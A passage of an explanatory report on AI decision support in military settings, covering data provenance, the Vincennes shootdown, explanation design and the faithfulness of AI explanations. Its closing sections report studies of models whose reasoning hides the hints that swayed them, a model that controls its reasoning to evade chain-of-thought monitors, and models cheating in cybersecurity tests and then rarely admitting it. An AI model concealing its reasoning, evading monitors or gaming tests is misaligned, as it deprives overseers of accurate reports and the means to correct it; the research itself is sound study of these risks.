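Assuming 2 percent of the correct records become wrong each year, 98 percent are still correct after one year and about 82 percent after ten. A list of 1,000 ten-year-old records would contain about 183 errors. Most would not involve schools, and a runway changes use less often than a rented warehouse. But a commander who waives the re-check for a whole list accepts these errors without knowing which records contain them.

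### Proving that nobody altered the data

Digital signatures can protect a record's history from tampering. The software computes a hash, a short string of characters that in practice changes if anyone alters even one pixel of an image. It then combines the hash with a private key, which only the sender holds, to produce a signature. The receiver uses a matching public key to check that this sender signed exactly this image. The check works without a network connection, so a unit that has lost its links can still run it.

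Cropping or compressing an image also changes its hash. The program that makes the change therefore has to sign the new version and include the hash of the original, so investigators can trace the image back to the sensor. An enemy who steals a private key can sign false images, so receivers need an up-to-date list of cancelled keys. A unit that has been offline for a week may not have the latest list.

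In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*. The guidance recommends that organisations track where data came from, use hashes and signatures that can withstand future quantum computers, and log changes in a signed ledger that allows additions but not deletions. The main risks it covers are weaknesses in the data supply chain, malicious changes to data, and drift.

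These measures might not have saved the school at Minab. A signature shows who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since, which protects against an enemy inserting false data. It would not have shown that the Minab record was out of date. The guidance treats drift as a shift in the overall statistics of the incoming data, which a single converted building would not cause. Catching a record that was once correct but no longer is requires dates and fresh observation.

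### Counting the same report twice

Provenance also shows whether two reports are really one. Suppose an analyst thinks the odds that a missile launcher is hiding in a certain wood are 1 to 4, or 20 percent. An informant then reports seeing it. From experience, the analyst judges that such a report is four times as likely if the launcher is there as if it isn't. This figure is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by it:

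1/4 × 4 = 1, or odds of 1 to 1, which is 50 percent

An allied agency has received the same informant's report, rewritten it and passed it on. The fusion software treats the allied version as a second source and multiplies again:

1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, or odds of 4 to 1, which is 80 percent

The launcher now looks likely to be there, at 80 percent, although nobody has learned anything new. A third copy of the report would raise the figure to 94 percent. Because 80 percent would be correct if two informants had each seen the launcher independently, the operator can't tell from the number alone whether it is right.

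Sources can also partly overlap. Two analysts who study the same satellite image may catch each other's mistakes, but a decoy in the image can fool both. The second opinion adds some evidence, but less than a new image would. If the second opinion's likelihood ratio, given the first, is 1.5 instead of 4, it raises the probability from 50 to 60 percent.

Double counting can also make a position look too precise. If two reports each place a launcher with a typical error of 100 metres, and the errors are independent, averaging them reduces the error to about 71 metres, but if the second report is a copy of the first, the error is still 100 metres. Engineers who don't know how far two sources overlap can use covariance intersection, a cautious method of combining estimates that would leave the figure at 100 metres. This avoids false confidence but loses some precision when the sources are independent.

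Software can detect exact copies by comparing hashes. A rewritten report has a different hash, so the software needs the "wasDerivedFrom" link to match it to its original. Intelligence agencies often remove such links to protect their informants. They could instead give each source a code that reveals nothing about the person but stays the same in every report. Language models can also remove these links if they combine five reports into a paragraph beginning "multiple sources indicate" without stating where each came from.

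The same caution applies to reviewers who all start from one database entry, and to news about Minab. Aydogan, Sofokleous10 and Straight Arrow News all report that commanders bypassed warnings, but all three repeat CNN's reporting and so depend on the same three unnamed sources.

### Training data and operational data

The data that trained a model and the data it processes in use both need provenance, for different reasons.

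| | Training data | Operational data |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | The examples from which the model learned | The images, reports and records it is processing now |
| What its provenance can reveal | Missing terrain or seasons, unreliable labels, tampering, test images that were also used in training | The age of a record, its original source, hidden copies, changes made in transit |
| Who mostly needs it | Engineers, before they field or update a model | Operators during a decision, and investigators afterwards |

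Records of where training data came from and how it was labelled can explain a pattern of errors. If a detector keeps mistaking fuel tankers for launchers, engineers might find that one contractor labelled both as "launcher". They can also check whether the test images were among the training images, in which case the detector's score may overstate how well it handles new images. But training records would seldom explain why a particular building is on today's target list, so an investigator needs the operational record for that. From what officials have described, the error at Minab was in the operational data, so retraining a model would not have corrected it.

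When asked about a base, a language model may combine the reports it was given with something it learned in training, perhaps from a web page written years earlier. Its operators usually can't trace what it learned in training to a source or a date. One safeguard is to require a link to a specific record for every factual claim in a summary and to mark any claim without one as unsupported. Someone still has to check that the linked record supports the claim, because models can cite a real record that doesn't contain it.

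Operational data can also become training data. Suppose engineers retrain a detector on the boxes that analysts accepted during a campaign. If the analysts accepted most of them without looking closely, the new version learns the old version's mistakes as correct answers. Its test results may even improve if the test labels came from the same clicks. Engineers can limit this by recording, for each label, whether an analyst only clicked "accept", someone drew the box independently, or a later image confirmed the object.

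## What does an explanation need that a dashboard lacks?

A dashboard displays current conditions and summary figures, such as which feeds are live and how many contacts are on the map, without relating them to a particular decision. A decision-grade explanation (a working term, not an official standard) gives an operator enough information to accept, reject or delay one specific recommendation in the time available.

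An operator may need such an explanation even when every sensor works and the data is only seconds old. In 1988, the consoles on an American cruiser showed correct, current data about an airliner, but the crew shot it down because they believed it was an attacking fighter.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US military officer, at first said the plane had been diving outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation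 found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

Fogarty's report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), draws on tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system. The tapes show that the aircraft climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit, but several sailors remembered it flying much lower.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the system | Altitude according to the crew |
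|---|---|---|
| 20 nautical miles | 10,000 feet | 10,000 feet, in a radio warning to the aircraft |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet, as an air controller recalled |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet, as a tracking operator recalled |
| 8 nautical miles, at impact | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet, as the missile supervisor recalled |

Some of these memories may come from the wrong moment. Fogarty traced one sailor's figure of 7,800 feet to the falling wreck, 33 seconds after the hit. But the tactical information coordinator, who passed reports on air contacts over an internal voice circuit, did announce a falling altitude in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire.

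The captain, Will Rogers, relied mainly on four large screens that showed each contact's position, course and speed, but not its live altitude. To find the altitude, someone had to select the aircraft on a console and read a number from a small text display. A single reading of 11,000 feet doesn't show whether an aircraft is climbing or diving, so the operator also had to remember the previous reading and compare the two. The crew had to do this during a gun battle, after one gun had jammed and a hard turn had thrown books and equipment off the desks.

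Rogers did not normally use his own text display and relied on spoken reports. His air warfare adviser had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the report of a dive without checking it, according to General George Crist, the head of Central Command, who reviewed the findings.

The evidence that the plane was a fighter was also thin. An operator had selected the airliner as it left the airport, and his friend-or-foe display briefly showed a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. But the area the equipment was searching stayed near the airport for almost 90 seconds instead of following the airliner, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. Another crew member then labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen, where nobody could see that the label depended on one momentary reading.

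The screen also showed the airliner's corridor as a single line, although the corridor was 20 nautical miles wide. The plane was a little over 3 nautical miles from the centre. Rogers found this suspicious because the airliners he had seen kept to the middle.

Rogers later offered another explanation for the report of a dive. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, examines and supports it. The Vincennes had first labelled the airliner as track 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, reported the same aircraft as 4131, and Aegis adopted that number without alerting anyone. The number 4474 then went to a US Navy attack jet descending far to the southeast. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, someone typed in the number and correctly reported a descent, but the descending aircraft was the Navy jet.

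The ship's data supports part of this account. A fire-control operator called up track 4474 for five seconds in the critical period, when that number was assigned to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots and the airliner at about 380, yet the Vincennes afterwards reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy history, treats the confusion over track numbers as fact.

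Fogarty instead suspected stress. He thought that the coordinator, convinced he was tracking an F-14, might have unconsciously distorted the data to fit, or mixed up range and altitude. Fogarty also ruled out two aircraft having shared the number 4131, but that doesn't rule out someone having typed in 4474. Both explanations could be right. The operator called up the other aircraft at least 45 seconds before the coordinator's final reports of a dive, so confusion over numbers could have started the belief and stress could have sustained it.

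Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because a climbing aircraft nine miles away could still attack and this one had not answered repeated warnings. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his system's data. A better display would have removed one of several reasons to fire.

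Some people nearby correctly doubted that the aircraft was a fighter. An officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, thought that track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*. He had seen a gradual climb and no sign of a fighter's radar. But Cox writes that Carlson assumed the Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, had a better picture than he did, and kept his assessment to himself. Nobody turned the suggestion of an airliner into a question that could be answered in the remaining time, such as whether the plane was still climbing.

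Fogarty recommended giving crews the option to show altitude on the large screens. Crowe proposed displaying "ascending" or "descending", and finding a way to separate crucial information from the rest. Displaying either word would have spared the crew from comparing altitude readings, but they would still have had to realise that a climb suggested an airliner.

### What the explanation should contain

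The US Army's research laboratory developed one of the main frameworks for explaining what software is doing, the situation awareness-based agent transparency model (Chen, Procci and colleagues, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, 2014). It has three levels, similar to Endsley's levels of situation awareness. As Chen, Barnes and colleagues describe them, the first covers an agent's current actions and plans, the second its reasoning, and the third its projection of future outcomes. The third level also includes the chance of failure and the uncertainty in the predictions, according to *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020).

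For a recommendation to fire, these levels would cover what the software proposes, why, and what it predicts if the crew fires or waits. But the model mainly concerns agents that carry out their own plans, such as a robot accompanying an infantry squad. The robot's plan is stored in its software, but an air defence system has no such record of an approaching aircraft's intentions. It could therefore display all its reasoning and still be wrong about the aircraft.

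An explanation also needs to be contrastive, because people usually want to know why one thing is the case rather than another. The computer scientist Tim Miller made this requirement prominent in a 2019 review of research from philosophy and psychology. An officer who asks "why is this a fighter?" often means "why a fighter rather than an airliner?" A list of everything that raised the software's score may not answer that. The aircraft near the Vincennes had left an airport shared by military and civilian flights, was heading for the ship and did not reply, all of which could be true of a fighter or an airliner. Its climb was more useful for telling them apart because it fitted an airliner better than a diving attacker.

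Explanations can also answer "why not" and "what if" questions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the types that researchers have studied. An operator could ask a "what if" question to find out which new fact would reverse a recommendation.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues treated the problem as one of teamwork. In their 2014 work on "coactive design", they proposed that people and machines that depend on each other need observability, predictability and directability. The operator must be able to see the machine's relevant condition, anticipate what it will do, and redirect it. For an explanation, directability means that the operator can act on a doubt, such as by pointing a camera at the contact or holding the launch.

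Together with the failures at sea and at Minab, these ideas suggest eight things that an operator needs:

- the claim, including what the software recommends
- the independent evidence for it, with copies of the same report counted once
- the age of that evidence
- the software's confidence, alongside how often it was right when it was this confident before
- the best rival account of the same facts
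- what would distinguish the two accounts, and how long it would take to find out
- any missing inputs
- the time left to decide, and the cost of waiting

Software can supply most of what an explanation needs from timestamps, source records, test results and a map of its dependencies, without revealing how an AI model works internally. A rival account is harder to supply. A language model could propose one but might invent something implausible, so for common decisions it is safer to start from a short list written by experienced operators.

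### One contact on two displays

Suppose a frigate is patrolling a strait when an unidentified aircraft approaches. The dashboard shows this row:

| Track | Assessment | Confidence | Range | Speed | Altitude | Friend-or-foe reply | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2207 | Attack aircraft | 91% | 48 km | 200 m/s | 3,100 m | None | Engage |

Every entry may be an accurate report of what the system holds. A decision-grade explanation of the same contact might look like this:

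| Element | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Claim | Track 2207 is an attack aircraft closing on the ship. Recommendation: engage. |
| Independent evidence | Radar shows it closing. The ship also picked up a military radar signal from that direction. A second ship's "hostile" report repeats the same signal. |
| Age of the evidence | Radar: 2 seconds. Signal: 6 minutes, from before this aircraft took off. |
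| Confidence and track record | 91%. In trials near coasts, 26 of 40 contacts that scored 90% or more were hostile. |
| Best rival account | A cargo flight, due to leave the same airport 25 minutes ago, with no recorded departure. |
| What would distinguish them | A cargo flight would keep climbing. This aircraft has climbed 600 metres in the past minute. The airport tower can confirm the flight in about 40 seconds. |
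| Missing inputs | The ship has received no civilian codes since a fault at 14:20, so "no reply" means little. |
| Time left and cost of waiting | 140 seconds until it is 20 km away. After that, the ship has time to fire one interceptor instead of two. |

An officer who sees only the first table sees a high score, no friendly reply and an instruction to engage, and may well shoot down a cargo plane. The second table removes most of the reason to fire immediately. It shows that the signal came from something else, that a problem on the ship caused the missing reply, and that only 65 percent of aircraft given a score of 91 percent have turned out to be hostile.

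The climb lowers the probability further. Suppose the software ignores changes in altitude, and a steady climb is four times as likely from a civilian flight as from an attacker. The odds that the contact is hostile then fall from 26:14 to 26:56, which is a probability of about 32 percent. This is still far too high for the officer to ignore the aircraft.

The best choice is therefore to delay and call the tower. The deadline comes from dividing the remaining 28 kilometres by the aircraft's speed:

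(48,000 − 20,000) / 200 = 140 seconds

A 40-second call leaves 100 seconds to spare, but waiting past the deadline would mean using one interceptor against an attacker instead of two. If each interceptor has an independent 80 percent chance of hitting, the risk that an attacker gets through would rise from 4 percent to 20 percent.

The explanation could also keep the officer from making the opposite mistake of assuming that a climbing aircraft must be harmless. If the tower replies that the cargo flight is still at the gate, the crew can rule out that flight and has better reason to fire. The crew of the Vincennes knew the danger of waiting too long. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark the year before, and the U.S. Department of Defense report lists that attack among the influences on Rogers's decision.

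An enemy may try to make the rival account look true. Crowe pointed out that an attacker might fly in an air corridor to confuse its target. The most useful checks are therefore hard to fake. If the enemy controls the airport, the tower's answer is less reliable, and the officer would want a pilot or a camera to look at the aircraft. Fogarty considered visual identification the only positive way to tell a civilian aircraft from a hostile one.

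### Why people click through warnings

A display could present the missing civilian codes as a warning, but people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many that didn't matter, a problem known as alert fatigue. Paying less attention is often a reasonable response to a badly designed system. If 196 of the 200 warnings during a watch are unimportant, an officer who dismisses every one is right 98 percent of the time, and each harmless dismissal strengthens the habit of dismissing them.

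Checking them all may also be impossible. At 20 seconds each, 200 warnings take 67 minutes. An officer with about 7 minutes can check 20, and if he picks them at random, he will on average find 0.4 of the four that matter. If engineers cut the list to the 20 most serious and keep three of those four, he can find all three in the same time. Removing warnings can therefore make people safer even if one of those removed was valid. The engineers still need to know which warnings they removed and check whether any mattered.

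A warning's wording, timing and appearance affect whether people respond to it. The message "Data quality degraded" doesn't identify the affected decision or suggest what to do. If a warning appears after a commander has announced a decision, the operator has to contradict a superior to act on it but can dismiss it with one click. If a system uses the same yellow box for a late weather update and a school on the target list, operators can't tell them apart by colour or position.

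Designers can choose how much a warning interrupts the operator:

| Design | What the operator must do | Where it fits best | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive warning | Nothing | Small doubts, or decisions that take seconds | People stop noticing it |
| Required reason for override | Give a reason before continuing | Serious doubts, with a minute or more available | People enter whatever reason is quickest |
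| Hard stop | Correct the problem, or get someone with authority to lift the stop | Rare, grave errors that staff have time to check | It blocks an urgent action that was right |

Requiring operators to give a reason for an override makes them pause and leaves a record. If they keep entering "sensor known to be faulty", engineers know to repair the sensor or suppress the warning. Choosing from a short list of specific reasons is quicker than typing one, but the list should not include "operational necessity", which would fit almost any override. For the unidentified aircraft, the officer might have to select "visually identified" or "attack already under way" before firing if another explanation has not been ruled out. Even this may take too long if a missile is seconds from impact, so the crew needs a way to skip this step and explain afterwards.

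Hard stops change behaviour more, but they can also cause harm. In a hospital trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a near-absolute block on prescribing a dangerous combination of two drugs. Clinicians were much more likely to abandon the combination, but the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A crew under attack could face a similar problem if a false warning locked its launcher.

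A hard stop is more suitable for a planned strike on a fixed building. The software could keep the building off a strike list until someone has examined a recent image, and an hour's delay would often matter little. Senior officers reportedly waived the re-check before the Minab strike, so lifting the stop should require approval from someone who isn't responsible for filling the target list. Each approval should cover only one building, so that a single signature can't bypass hundreds of warnings.

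### Can operators afford the time?

A serious objection to fuller explanations is that people in combat have no time to read them. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a research review, reports that simulations based on the transparency model improved performance and trust, but operators had more work and took longer to decide under some conditions. The explanation of track 2207 has more than 150 words and would take about 40 seconds to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. That is longer than the time between the coordinator's first late report of a dive and Rogers's decision to fire.

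A layered display can shorten this. The top layer might read: "Attack aircraft, or delayed cargo flight. Climbing. Call the tower. 140 seconds left." An officer can read that in about four seconds. A second layer, one click down, would show the evidence and its age, which a second operator could check while the officer makes the call. A third layer would hold the full source history, mainly for engineers and investigators.

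Coast Guard staff in Boston asked for something similar when they helped design AI tools for search and rescue. *Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center* (Haque, Lapadula et al., 2024) describes a mock-up that proposes answers for a form during a distress call. It labels them "suggested", links them to the transcript and underlines doubtful words, such as "no, ours" where the caller had given the boat's name, No Oars. The staff liked being able to go straight to the source, but they wanted the transcript hidden during the call because it might distract or bias them. The researchers had not yet tested whether the features helped people catch errors.

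Crews can also prepare much of this before an operation. They can agree on the most likely alternative explanations for a contact in the area, such as an airliner, a friendly helicopter or a decoy, and on the quickest check for each. They can find out how to reach the airport tower and decide who will call it. The Vincennes had flight schedules on board, but Cox writes that the sailor who checked them missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the airports were in different time zones and the plane was late. Software could convert the times in advance and keep a delayed flight on the screen as "not yet departed".

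Crews can use a short explanation more easily if they have practiced. Fogarty proposed missile exercises in which some of the approaching drones would fly like airliners, with the right codes, close to simulated attackers. A crew that has trained this way needs only the word "climbing" to remember what a climb suggests and what to check next.

Layering also carries a risk, because people under pressure may never open the lower layers. The Vincennes in effect had a layered display, with position and speed on the large screens and altitude in a lower layer, on the consoles. Altitude was the most useful fact for telling an airliner from a diving fighter. Designers should use the top layer to show the facts that would expose the mistakes an operator is most likely to make.

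## Do explanation methods show how the AI really reached its output?

Records and test results can supply most of a decision-grade explanation, but they don't show why an AI model gave a particular output. Researchers have developed many methods to explain individual outputs, but some produce convincing explanations that are wrong. The important property is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output.

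Suppose a detector marks a missile launcher in the snow, and a heat map highlights the launch tubes, which an analyst would find reasonable. If the detector was really responding to the tyre tracks beside the vehicle, it will also mark any heavy lorry that leaves similar tracks, and the map will have given the analyst false confidence.

Even a faithful explanation may not be enough to base a decision on. Preece, Braines and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, imagine software that detects sudden "violent" movement on a marketplace camera. The software could truthfully highlight the movements that set off the alarm, but nearby microphones have picked up rhythmic chanting, and someone who knows the region recognises a harmless dance. They therefore want an explanation to trace the output to the model's internal state, justify the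 conclusion, and show that a person or system considered the harmless alternative.

### Heat maps for image detectors

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a detector's score. Some methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the score falls.

Heat maps can expose a detector that has learned a shortcut. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. The explanation highlighted the snow rather than the animal. A military detector could go wrong in the same way if most of its training images of launchers came from one base.

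A heat map shows where the important pixels are, but not how the network used them. In a 2019 example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked much alike on the same photograph of a dog.

One of the two main ways researchers test faithfulness is to delete what the explanation marks as important. Suppose covering the tenth of an image that a heat map marks as most important lowers the network's score from 92 to 35, while covering a random tenth lowers it only to 88. The map has then probably identified something that matters to the output. But the score may also fall because a partly covered image is unlike anything in the training data. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues got around this by retraining the network on the altered images, and found that several popular methods were no better than chance at picking the important pixels.

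The second test is to randomise the model. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's settings with random ones, which destroys what it has learned. A faithful map should then change a great deal. Simple gradient maps did, but maps from guided backpropagation barely changed, as if that method were only tracing edges in the photograph.

Later work has cast doubt on both the maps and the tests. Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that a map of meaningless noise easily passes the randomisation test, so a pass proves little. Adebayo and another team found in 2022 that common explanation methods could reveal a shortcut if researchers already suspected it, but were ineffective if researchers didn't know what to look for. An engineer should therefore treat a heat map as a source of suspicions to test. If it highlights the tyre tracks, the engineer can paint them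 out in a few hundred images and see whether the detections disappear.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. It suits software that combines a few meaningful inputs, such as a vehicle's shape and a radar signal. The best-known version, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing winnings among members of a team:

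φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the credit for feature i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the score when the software has only the features in the set S. The sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. In effect, the method adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the score rises when it adds feature i.

Suppose a launcher score depends on two features:

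| Features available | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Shape only | 40 |
| Radar signal only | 20 |
| Both | 90 |

With two features there are only two orders, so each counts for half:

Shape = ½ × (40 − 10) + ½ × (90 − 20) = 50

Radar signal = ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (90 − 40) = 30

The credits add up to 80, which is the rise from 10 to 90. But if the radar signal turned out to come from something else, the score would fall to 40, because the two features together raise it by much more than the sum of their separate effects. An officer who reads "radar signal: 30" may assume that the score would fall only to 60.

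Duplicate reports can also make an explanation misleading. Suppose two inputs repeat one informant's claim, and either alone raises the score from 10 to 90. Each gets a credit of 40, so they look like two separate pieces of support, even though removing just one would leave the score at 90.

The software also has to fill in a value for each "missing" feature. It usually takes these values from other cases, and choosing different cases can change the credits. When there are many features, the software can't try every combination, so it often relies on a sample. Just 20 features have more than a million subsets. In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for reasonably complex models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. As a simpler approach, they suggest settling on the exact question and then running the model repeatedly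 to answer it.

### Counterfactuals and past cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input, found by the software, that would have changed the output. For the unidentified aircraft on the frigate's display, the software might report that a civilian reply code would have changed "attack aircraft" to "airliner", but that no rate of climb would have. The officer would then know that the software ignores the climb and that he has to weigh it himself.

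Anyone can check a counterfactual by changing the input and running the model again. It is therefore reliable about that one change, but dozens of other changes may also flip the output. To pick the smallest, the software needs a rule for whether 500 metres of altitude is a bigger change than 20 knots of speed, and that rule is somewhat arbitrary. With images, the smallest change is often a scatter of altered pixels that no person would notice, which does not help an analyst.

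A counterfactual also describes the model, not the world. If transmitting a civilian code would have changed the label, an enemy can change it by transmitting one.

Another method shows the analyst similar past cases. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the software retrieves the stored images whose numbers are closest. An analyst might see that two of the three nearest matches turned out to be fuel tankers, a good reason to look again. If all the matches come from a desert and the present image shows a forest, the detector may not have been trained on similar scenes. The analyst may assume the images matched because the vehicles look alike, when the network actually matched them on their shadows. The display should show how each past outcome was confirmed.

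### Planners, and models that people can read

An optimiser that ranks routes or pairs weapons with targets can give a better account of itself, because it works with explicit limits and scores. Suppose it minimises a cost equal to minutes of flight plus 0.9 for every 100 kilograms of fuel:

| Route | Time | Fuel | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12 minutes | 900 kg | 20.1 | Recommended |
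| South | 15 minutes | 600 kg | 20.4 | Second |
| Centre | 9 minutes | 700 kg | 15.3 | Ruled out, crosses closed airspace |

A planner who wonders why the software rejected the quickest route gets the true reason, and can correct the software's information if the airspace reopened an hour ago. The table also shows that North barely beat South. If the weight on fuel were slightly more than 1 instead of 0.9, South would win.

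These figures are faithful because the optimiser used them, but they can't show whether 0.9 was a sensible weight. Some rejections also have no single cause, because two limits may rule out an option only in combination. A large optimiser may never have examined the option the planner has in mind. If a language model drafted the plan, it may describe scores that were never calculated.

Some machine learning models are simple enough for a person to read how they reach an output. A maintenance model might give a truck two points if its last service was over 10,000 kilometres ago and one point if its oil runs hot, and flag the truck if it scores three. Zhang and colleagues distinguish such inherently interpretable models from explainers added to a black box afterwards.

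Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read and stop trying to explain ones they can't. If a separate explanation were completely faithful, it would be equivalent to the original model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 percent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. In predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, a few rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts used.

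The usual reply is that this works when each input already means something, as age does. A single pixel means nothing by itself, and no model that a person could read from start to finish recognises vehicles or summarises reports as well as a large neural network. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, and these identified birds almost as well as ordinary networks. But Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that the comparisons could depend on details people don't see, such as traces of image compression.

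Both sides are right about different parts of a command system. A neural network may be necessary to find the launcher, but the step that ranks it against 40 other targets uses a few meaningful inputs, so Rudin's argument applies fully to that step. A military buyer could require the vendor to build a readable version of any such ranking and report how many more mistakes it makes than the black box. If it makes only one extra mistake in a thousand, the black box is hard to justify.

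### Why a language model's reasons are not a readout

A language model's stated reasons are generated text, so they can be wrong about how it reached its answer. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced what happened inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model as it added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

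Most leading models now generate written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer, because the model uses its earlier words to generate later ones. Researchers have tested this effect by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews this work and reports that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks.

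A more direct test is to add something to the prompt that changes the answer and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time, and the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so 39 percent of the time.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose settings are publicly available. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Where a model switched to that answer, another AI model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. This happened in 69.7 percent of 10,276 cases, and the rate ranged from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best. It depended strongly on the hint:

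| What the hint told the model | Swayed answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

Young left the sixth hint, a reordering of the options, out of this comparison because it swayed few answers.

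In a headquarters, the most likely influences on a model's answer are a commander's stated preference and an earlier draft of the same assessment, which resemble the two hints that the models acknowledged least. The experiments did not test military staff work, but an officer who writes "I think they'll cross at the northern bridge" in a request should not treat the model's agreement as a second opinion, even if its reasoning never mentions the remark.

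The exact percentages should be treated with caution because they depend on how the test is designed and scored. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test and 39 percent in Anthropic's. Young attributes the higher score partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. When Young scored responses by searching for key phrases and used AI judges only for unclear cases, the overall rate rose to 82.6 percent and Qwen3.5-27B moved from seventh place to first. A buyer could not safely choose between models on these scores. A model that mentions a hint may still misdescribe everything else that affected its answer.

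Users may also see less than the researchers did, because many products display only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same set of questions, found that the reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4 percent of 10,506 cases. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. Some of the gap may arise simply because a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning, but the operator misses the same information either way.

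An analyst who suspects that the commander's remark swayed an assessment can test this by running the request several times with the remark and several times without it. Repeated runs are needed because the output also varies by chance. If the northern bridge appears in nine of ten outputs with the remark but only four of ten without it, the remark affected the assessment, even if it doesn't appear in the rationale.

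### Is written reasoning still useful for monitoring?

Incomplete reasoning can still help a supervisor catch problems. A monitor, usually another AI model, checks the reasoning for signs of a mistake or forbidden action, and needs only some trace of the problem to detect it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls the reliability of such detection "monitorability", a term that covers detection from both the model's reasoning and its actions. OpenAI monitors its most advanced models this way in most settings, as one of several layers of protection.

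The method depends on models being unable to control what they write in their reasoning, but they have quickly become better at it. In March 2026, most models failed to follow instructions such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported success rates mostly below 10 percent, which OpenAI took as good news. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could follow such instructions in most of the shorter tests, compared with about one in six for its predecessor, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. In some simulated attacks, Astra used its tools without writing any reasoning.

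A model may also need less written reasoning than its readers assume. The newsletter Transformer reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra could solve, without writing down any reasoning, maths problems that take a human expert about half an hour. The text that a monitor reads may therefore contain only part of the model's reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. It adds that most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall. It also concludes that auditors need other methods besides reading the model's reasoning.

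Operators also cannot rely on asking the model afterwards. In July, Britain's safety institute reported that five leading models cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs in cybersecurity tests. When researchers asked about the cheating, the models said less than half the time that their behaviour was wrong, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Their written reasoning did not reliably reveal the cheating either.

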